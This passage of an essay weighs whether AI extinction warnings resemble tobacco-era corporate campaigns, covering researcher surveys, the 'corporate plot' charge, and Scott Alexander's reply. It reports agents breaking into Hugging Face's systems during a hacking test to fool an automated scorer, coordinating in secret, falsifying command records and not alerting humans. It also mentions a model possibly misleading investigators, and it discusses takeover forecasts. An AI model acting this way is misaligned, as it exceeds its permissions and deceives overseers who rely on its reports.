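Opinion seems to have shifted towards concern since then. In a 2024 survey by the same team, more than half of 1,580 researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more (Alexander, 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). In another survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

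Worried researchers may be keener to answer such surveys. Self-selection can have a large effect. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about her methods have made the results look less reliable than they are. In any case, someone who denied that smoking causes cancer was rejecting a settled finding by 1964, but a researcher who puts the AI risk at 1 per cent is not.

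### Forecasts and the Hugging Face attack

By 1954 doctors were counting deaths from lung cancer, whereas the worst outcomes that AI researchers describe have not happened. This alone does not set AI apart, because nobody had measured any ozone loss in 1974 either, when Molina and Rowland correctly predicted it. But chemists could measure the reactions behind that forecast in a laboratory. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that there is no past data for calibrating estimates of AI catastrophe. An independent academic can reasonably hold this view, and a company could also quote it to delay a rule.

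Some of the risk became observable in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026) describes their 91-page report. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool an automated scorer, which they believed would check whether they had got their answers honestly. The scorer never made that check. People had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, but the agents had already worked out how to get any answer.

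The agents set up message boards to work together, and some ended their own runs early to help the others. They falsified records of the commands they had run. A few briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. The investigators used an OpenAI model to help analyse thousands of pages of records, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but the main findings come from the investigators.

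Before this incident, critics could dismiss the idea of AI agents secretly cooperating against their operators as speculation. They can still say that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei concedes. He predicted in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People can check by September 2027 whether agents have become that capable.

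The evidence that AI could cause human extinction is still indirect. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, so her figure is a well-informed impression. On 10 September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon. Neither judgement has the kind of support that cancer statistics gave to warnings about smoking.

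### The charge that warnings serve the companies

Critics of the AI companies reverse the comparison with tobacco and say that the warnings are the corporate campaign. Some say the warnings are advertising, because an AI that could kill everyone must also be good enough to run a business. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay. Others say talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as copying artists' work and using scarce water.

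The most popular version is about competition. Safety rules have fixed costs, which large companies can more easily afford. If complying costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue, and a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends all of it. A coordinated slowdown might also keep the leading companies ahead. Amodei himself wrote that it would give AI developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also supports American export controls on China.

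Some funders of the warnings could benefit too. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes posts by the researcher Parker Thayer, who noted that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn fund AI safety groups and are also investors in Anthropic. The two men say they invested to help steer the company. Thayer called Jacob Coxon's resignation the start of a sophisticated publicity operation. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, agreed, calling it a "psy op". Within about a week, according to Karpf, Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's plan.

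The charge can be true even if nobody is lying, because people who sincerely fear AI may still prefer rules that suit the companies they work for or own. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands. But the danger could be real even if the rules benefit the companies, just as CFCs were destroying ozone even though the ozone treaty suited DuPont.

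### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that every version of the corporate plot theory is clearly false. He begins with experts outside the companies. Most of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest award for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company.

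Alexander then shows that Amodei was worried before he had anything to sell. A 62-page record from October 2013 shows him debating the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about it at length. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. This is strong evidence that he did not invent his fears to raise Anthropic's value.

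Alexander also says that such a plot would be very stupid. The argument has some merit, since a company cannot control what frightened politicians will do. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, which would hurt the leading companies most.

A few of Alexander's examples are less independent than he suggests. Hinton worked at Google until he began his public warnings. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 but recently joined the board of its foundation. Alexander's survey figures do not compare academics with company employees, so they cannot show that the two groups are equally worried. They do show that the worry is common among people with no AI company to promote, which is enough to answer the claim that it is merely advertising.

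Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the people giving the warnings believe them, but says their sincerity is no reason for everyone else to believe the warnings too. He writes that nearly the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement that has long discussed superintelligence, so its members' agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. That objection applies less to a survey of researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences.

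Alexander's evidence about motives also does not settle who should write the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but does not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone can agree with what Alexander says about Amodei's sincerity and still think Amodei should not decide how fast his competitors may develop AI.

It is also hard to understand why people who believe AI is dangerous keep building it. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin criticises Alexander for opposing the idea that worried employees should resign at once and warn the public. Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies get ahead and use their lead to make AI safer. Buterin replies that this is equivalent to an openly nationalist plan to win the race, since supporters of both think they must build dangerous AI first because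 they are the good ones. Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute much of its money, so he is unlikely to be trying to play down the risk. His criticism suggests that sincere fear does not reliably make a company cautious.

### Applying the five questions to AI

The answers to the five questions about conduct in a dispute differ from person to person, and AI companies belong partly in both columns of this table.

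| Question | People resisting AI regulation | People warning about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sponsor disclosed? | Partly. Leading the Future reports its donors, but Build American AI does not, and its paid influencers did not name it | Partly. Many large grants are public, but critics say Public First has disclosed little about its donors |
| Do private findings contradict public claims? | No document shows this | No document shows this, and Amodei's fears go back to 2013 |
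| Is the standard of proof applied evenly? | Often not. Lofgren's letter dismissed hypothetical risks from AI but warned of possible harm to American competitiveness | Not always. Cotra's estimate of how close the Hugging Face attack came to a takeover has no agreed measure behind it |
| Is the finding or the person the target? | Often the person, as with Coxon's past and the politics of METR's staff | Mostly the finding, though some dwell on who pays their critics |
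| Are apparently separate voices coordinated? | Yes in the influencer campaign and the vendor's anonymous accounts, but unproven for the backlash of September 2026 | Yes, and fairly openly, for *Pacing the Frontier*. Unproven for Coxon's resignation |

The documented cases of poor disclosure and hidden coordination are more serious on the side resisting regulation. Nobody has documented anything on the other side comparable to the vendor's fake extremist account. The Acutus news site may be another case, but its connection to Leading the Future is only partly established. By contrast, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists its signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist. Johnston argues that the backlash has received much less scrutiny than the safety groups' funding.

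The strongest evidence against the tobacco companies came from their private findings, and very little evidence of this kind has emerged about AI companies. The closest is a post by Coxon, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). He wrote that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public warnings are milder than what their leaders believe, which would be a small resemblance to tobacco and the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. But he was describing people's fears, whereas the cigarette companies' chemists had written down findings. His post is also only one person's account, and the companies' internal messages would be better evidence.
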